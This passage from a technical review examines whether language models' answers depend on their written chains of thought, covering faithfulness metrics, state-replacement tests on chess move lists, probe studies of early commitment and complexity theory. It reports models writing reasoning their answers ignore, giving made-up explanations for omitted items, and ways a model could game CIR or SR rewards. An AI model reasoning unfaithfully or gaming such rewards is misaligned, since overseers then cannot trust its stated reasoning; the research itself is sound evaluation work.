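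On a board task, CIR also depends on how early in the game the answer becomes fixed. If the answer is the knight's final square and the knight last moves at ply 3 of 15, a model that copies the square from its written states can answer from the third FEN onwards. Its CIR will be only about 0.2, even though its answer depends completely on those states. Asking about a piece that moves near the end of the list avoids this problem.

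Their other score, the *Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the chain. A program deletes explicit statements of the answer from the chain, which leaves $t'$. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then answers once with the question $q$ and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big\{\hat{y}(q, t') = \hat{y}(t')\big\}.$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's answer, so SR is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they differ. The score doesn't measure dependence, and a chain with missing steps can still get a 1. It also suits board tasks badly, because a verifier given only a perfect list of FENs doesn't have the question and can't identify which piece to look for. Checking the states exactly and comparing the last one with the answer is a better test of what SR measures.

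### What rewarding answers did to both scores

Qinan Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of problems that a program can grade, and rewarded only the answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was usually about as likely after a small part of the chain of reasoning as after all of it.

The researchers also trained the model to answer directly, to test whether it needed its reasoning chains. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the version trained to reason finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct version on average. On the other tasks, it finished 18 points ahead. This supports the explanation that rewarding right answers does not push a model to use a chain when it can learn the task without one. CIR and SR both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved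 by more than 50 points.

They tested two remedies. One was to train the model on good reasoning chains before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks with scores close to zero, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote out its reasoning as if teaching a student, and Qwen2.5-3B learned to imitate this reasoning without seeing the final answers. The table gives approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

| Example chains | CIR | SR |
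|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. On a task about rearranging a matrix, the model had previously written only a vague plan, but now it wrote out the matrix after each operation.

The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. These rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly do before. A model could earn a high SR just by repeating the question in its chain, so the researchers also used a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. A model could presumably also raise CIR by keeping its answer uncertain until the last few tokens,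 regardless of what it wrote before them.

All of these results come from small, older models. The fall in CIR on half the tasks is a reason to be cautious about rewarding answers alone, but it doesn't show how often newer models give answers that don't depend on their written steps.

### Replacing one written state

Altering a state is a more specific test than cutting the chain, because the evaluator can predict what a model that relies on the altered state will answer:

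1. Take a chain whose written states are all right.
2. Change one of them in a way that affects the answer but leaves the remaining moves legal.
3. Apply the remaining moves to the altered state by program. This gives the *counterfactual answer*, the one that follows from the alteration.
4. Delete everything the model wrote after the altered state and let it continue.
5. Compare its new answer with the counterfactual answer and the true one.

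For example, the prompt gives the six plies e2e4, e7e5, g1f3, b8c6, f1b5 and a7a6, and asks where the knight from g1 stands after them. In the FEN after ply 3, the evaluator changes `5N2` to `7N`, which moves the knight from f3 to h3. The last three plies remain legal, so the counterfactual answer is h3.

| What the model writes next | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the knight on h3 | h3 | The answer depended on the altered state. |
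| Keeps the knight on h3 | f3 | The answer came by another route. |
| "Wait, g1f3 puts the knight on f3" | f3 | The model read the altered state and rejected it. |
| Puts the knight on f3 without comment | f3 | The model ignored the state or corrected it silently. |
| Anything | Another square | The alteration disrupted the model. |

The test needs two controls. Some answers change whenever a model runs again, so the evaluator should also restart the model from the unaltered chain. The second control is to move a piece in the written chain that is irrelevant to the question. If that changes the answer as often as moving the knight does, the model is reacting to damaged text rather than to the knight's position.

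### When models learn to skip a written step

Wang and colleagues used this kind of replacement in their small models of arithmetic modulo 97. Each problem has the form $a \times b \pm c$. The model writes $d \pm c$, where $d$ should be the product, and then the answer. The researchers replaced $d$ with a random number and compared the model's predictions before and after. Let $P_i$ be its probabilities for the 97 possible answers to problem $i$ after its own written step, and $\tilde{P}_i$ its probabilities after the replacement. The *interventional distribution sensitivity* (IDS) and the *interventional non-flip rate* (INR) are

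$$\text{IDS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_i, \tilde{P}_i\big), \qquad \text{INR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max P_i = \arg\max \tilde{P}_i\big\}.$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. INR is the share of problems on which the most likely answer stays the same. Stepwise reasoning gives a high IDS and an INR near 0, while skip-step reasoning gives an IDS near 0 and an INR near 1.

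INR does not measure whether the new answer follows from the altered step. A model that answers at random after every alteration would get an INR of about 1%, just like one that follows every alteration perfectly. A board test should therefore count how many answers match the counterfactual answer, not just how many change.

The researchers then looked at when models learn to skip the written step. They corrupted the training data by replacing a number in the problem with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and the $d$ in the written step with probability $\varepsilon_2$. The training answers always came from the uncorrupted problem. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, a model that works from the written step can get about 90% of answers right, while one that works from the problem can get about 99%.

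At each level of noise in the problem ($\varepsilon_1$), INR stayed close to 0 until the noise in the written step passed a threshold, then rose steeply. The threshold depended on $\varepsilon_1$ and was generally higher than $\varepsilon_1$, so models kept using the written step even when it was slightly less reliable than the problem.

Models also used the written step when there was no noise, although working directly from the problem would also have given perfect answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simpler rules, since answering from the written step takes one operation instead of two. When they made the problem longer, models began to skip the written step only at higher noise levels.

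With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, the same model began training with stepwise reasoning, went through a mixed phase in which its predictions became almost uniform whenever the problem and the written step disagreed, and ended with skip-step reasoning. When the two noise levels were swapped, it kept using the written step. The timing of the phases varied a lot between random starting points.

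In the mixed phase, the answer depends on both the problem and the written step. INR is still low because the prediction is almost uniform, so no single answer is consistently the most likely. A low INR is therefore weak evidence that the model reasons purely step by step.

These models had three layers and were trained only on this task, so the thresholds don't transfer to chatbots. But the incentive to ignore the written steps may well transfer. If training data often pairs wrong steps with right answers, a model can do better by ignoring the steps.

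### When the model corrects the alteration

Replacement has a serious weakness, because an altered state contradicts the prompt and a capable model may correct it. If the model outputs "Wait, g1f3 puts the knight on f3" and answers f3, it has clearly processed the altered chain, but a test based only on the answer will count that answer as independent of the chain.

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers one digit at a time, and put 256 of its chains of thought into a standard form. They then changed a digit in one step and looked at the next number the model wrote. On average across five kinds of step, that number reflected the change 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

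They also let the model continue freely after the alteration. People labelled 60 of the continuations, and a language model labelled 3,072.

| What the model did | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a needless step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
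| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

According to the human labels, a test based on final answers would detect dependence in only 2 of the 60 chains. That would be misleading, because the model explicitly responded to the altered text in 44 of them. But we can't count all 44 as dependent on that basis, because the model needs another way to get the right sum to notice that the written one is wrong. Kang and colleagues also point out that the model could write an apparent correction to justify an answer it already had.

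An evaluator should therefore report corrections separately. Suppose that out of 100 altered chains, 30 lead to the counterfactual answer, 45 contain an explicit correction, and 25 lead to the true answer with no correction. The alteration determined the answer in 30% of all chains and in about 55% of those without a correction. Neither figure is the true rate of dependence, but together they show how much the result changes with the way corrections are counted.

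### When measuring changes the effect

Kang and colleagues suspected that altering a step made the model rely on it less. They tested this by controlling the model's attention pattern, which determines how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded the patterns from 20 other, unaltered additions and forced the model to use them while it read an altered chain.

For the most closely studied step, the model wrote the counterfactual number 73.3% of the time with these normal attention patterns, but only 21.1% of the time when it could set its own attention. With patterns recorded from other altered chains, it did so 14.7% of the time, so forcing a pattern on the model can't by itself explain the rise. The model apparently relies less on a step that looks wrong.

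The result also depended on which layers were changed. Swapping the model's internal values in the middle layers, from about the 5th to the 19th, made the counterfactual number the most common result. Swaps in earlier or later layers mostly left the original number in place. One possible reason is that the early layers check for inconsistencies, so they miss a change made after them.

An ordinary replacement test can therefore find little dependence in a model that normally uses its chain. But 73.3% isn't the natural rate either, because forcing an attention pattern is also an intervention. The effect was weaker for most of the other steps. A model can also easily add three-digit numbers without a chain, so it has another way to reach the answer when a step looks suspicious.

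On a board task, the evaluator can at least make the alteration harder to spot. If the altered state shows a knight on h3 immediately after the move g1f3, it contradicts the move beside it. But if the knight last moved 20 plies ago and the evaluator changes its square in every state since then, those states are consistent with each other, and the model can find the error only by going back to the knight's last move.

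Models follow the inserted text much more often when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Over 99% of normal responses included an expected item, in this case Einstein. They then inserted an instruction in the model's thinking section to leave that item out, with either an absurd or a plausible reason.

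| Model | Expected item, no insertion | Absurd reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

Text in the chain can control an answer. However, the inserted sentence was an instruction, not an intermediate result, so the experiment doesn't show that models normally rely on the results they write.

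The results from Hao and colleagues show that asking a model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for a test. When the models were asked why the item was missing, their answers acknowledged an absurd reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases and usually gave a different, made-up explanation.

### Answers formed before the chain ends

Several studies from 2026 looked for when a model settles on its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) made models answer at different points in their reasoning chains. The answer often stabilised early, and in many cases it never changed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also forced early answers and trained *probes*, small programs that read a model's internal values, to predict when the model could stop reasoning. Stopping at the point a probe predicted reduced accuracy less than stopping every chain at a fixed fraction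 of its length, so the point of commitment varies between chains, and a probe can partly detect this variation.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes that could often read DeepSeek-R1's answer to a multiple-choice question well before the chain of thought ended. It calls reasoning that continues after that point "performative", as opposed to genuine.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared, step by step, when a model committed to the correct answer internally and when that answer appeared in its written chain. They tested nine models on seven benchmarks and counted a model as committed once its internal values gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. The two signals matched on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the about 168,000 mismatches, the model went on writing while its internal preference for the answer hardly changed.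 Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially unchanged.

One of the seven benchmarks, which asks who holds what after a series of swaps, is similar to a board task. Agreement on it averaged about 75% across the nine models, compared with 27% on the planning benchmark ProsQA. The overall figure of 61.9% is therefore a poor guide to agreement on any one kind of task.

A model can commit to an answer early and still have relied on its written steps. In a board task, the first few plies may settle the answer, so nothing the model writes about later plies will change it. The test should therefore compare the point at which the model settles on an answer with the point at which its written states first determine that answer. The model must have reached the answer some other way only if it settled on it before the written states determined it.

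A probe that seems to detect the model's final answer can also be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict which candidate it would mention and another to predict its final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, while the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

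A probe could easily read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, and 85.7% of the time one token before. Similarly, a probe that finds "f3" in a chess chain of thought may have found the square in the next line of the game.

This doesn't account for all the evidence for early answers. When Han and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. The model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment, so the comparison doesn't show which difference reversed the result.

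### Answers computed during the chain

Models that can't easily solve a problem in advance seem to behave differently. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models short systems of equations, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2, and asked for A. They trained probes to read each variable's value in Qwen2.5-7B before and during the chain of thought.

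| Variable | Calculations needed | Probe accuracy before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

According to linear probes, the model had made some progress on the one-step value before it started writing, but very little on the answer. Linear probes can miss information that a model stores nonlinearly.

Kudo and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal values with values from a different problem. Once the chain of reasoning was complete, replacing the values for its later part could change the answer, but replacing the values for the problem statement did not. They conclude that these chains are faithful.

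Their result and that of *Schrödinger's CoT* are compatible, although both concern arithmetic. GPT-OSS-20B could probably add three-digit numbers without a chain of thought, while Qwen2.5-7B had not solved the equations before it began to write. Replacing internal values may also give a model less opportunity to detect a contradiction than changing the text does.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, reached the opposite conclusion with a similar method. They replaced a model's internal values at the chain's tokens with values from a run without a chain. Let $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$ be the resulting drop in the log-probability of a reference answer, and $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$ the drop after replacing the same number of random tokens outside the chain. Rises count as zero. Their measure of *CoT-mediated influence* (CMI) is

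$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}, \qquad \text{Bypass} = 1 - \text{CMI},$$

with a small constant in place of the denominator when both drops are close to zero. A bypass score of 1 means that disturbing the chain did no more damage than disturbing other text.

Four of the eight main test prompts used by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues had a bypass score of 1, including both factual questions. The lowest score, 0.436, came from a logic problem. These results are weak evidence for their claim that bypass is the dominant pattern. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was very small and gave even the most likely reference answer a probability of only about one in 200,000, so the test measured changes in the probability of text that the model would almost never write. CMI is also an average over layers, and four of the prompts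 showed the maximum influence in some group of layers even though their averages were much lower.

These experiments suggest that a model's answer is less likely to depend on its written steps when the problem is easy enough for the model to solve without them.

### What theory says about long move lists

A list of moves can be so long that no model of a given size could track it without writing something down. This is because a transformer runs a fixed number of layers before it writes each token, however long the prompt is. It processes the prompt's tokens largely in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence.

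In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) describe a chess task in which a model receives a starting position and a list of moves, written as start and end squares, and must give the final position. They showed that this is at least as hard as *permutation composition*, in which the solver must work out where five objects end up after a series of swaps.

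The proof turns swaps into chess moves. Black has a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The following 12 plies exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, while a white piece steps back and forth between a1 and b1:

`a8a7 a1b1 c8c6 b1a1 a7c7 a1b1 c6a6 b1a1 c7c8 a1b1 a6a8 b1a1`

Similar sequences exchange the other pairs, so a program can translate any list of swaps into a list of moves, one swap at a time. A model that can determine whether the rook is back on a8 at the end has solved the original problem about swaps.

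UCI moves don't name the piece, so the solver has to know the result of all the earlier swaps. The proof relies on this, and Merrill and colleagues note that standard algebraic notation may make the task easier.

The last part of the argument comes from complexity theory. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, whose circuits don't get deeper as the input gets longer. Composing permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits may grow deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track chess positions correctly for move lists of every length.

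A chain gets around the limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so the number of consecutive operations grows with the length of the chain. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a chain whose length grows in proportion to the input length is enough for permutation composition. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length may be too short, since *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that such chains add little power.

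### Why the theory says little about ten moves

The argument depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which most complexity theorists believe but no one has proved. If the two classes were the same, the conclusion about chess would not follow.

The theory also concerns lists of unlimited length. For any particular length, a transformer with enough layers can do the task without a chain, but the theory doesn't give the number of layers needed. In the construction above, a single swap takes 12 plies, so a list of ten moves is too short to contain one.

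A model can also combine moves in parallel. To compose ten swaps, it can combine neighbouring pairs into five results, then keep pairing the results until one remains, which takes four rounds. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that models trained on permutations learn a procedure of this kind, called an associative scan. Even the small Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, far more than the four rounds needed for ten moves, although a round may take more than one layer.

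Merrill and colleagues also trained small transformers on lists of permutations. The number of layers needed for 90% accuracy grew with the length of the list, as the theory predicts. But it grew even for an easier kind of permutation problem that, in theory, might not require extra layers. In practice, models may therefore need a chain of thought sooner than the proof implies.

The question asked also affects whether a model needs the written steps. A model can tell whose turn it is from whether the number of plies is odd or even, which is a problem in TC⁰ at any length. To locate one knight, it can often look up the few moves that involve that knight and ignore the rest. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives this ability to look back at the whole input as a reason transformers track states so well despite their limits.

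The evaluator has to test each model to find the list length at which it starts to need its chain. They can give it lists of 10, 30, 100 and 300 plies, ask for the complete final FEN, and compare its accuracy with and without a chain. If the model gets 95% right both ways at 10 plies, it may not need a chain at that length. If it gets 90% right with a chain and 2% without one at 100 plies, nearly all of its correct answers at that length required it to write something first.

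Written steps can improve a model's answers without containing the correct states, since the maze models trained on swapped chains also did better with irrelevant text than with none. The evaluator therefore still has to alter a written state and see whether the answer changes to match. Long lists work best for this test, because a model that can't work out the position from the prompt is less able to correct the alteration or find the answer another way.
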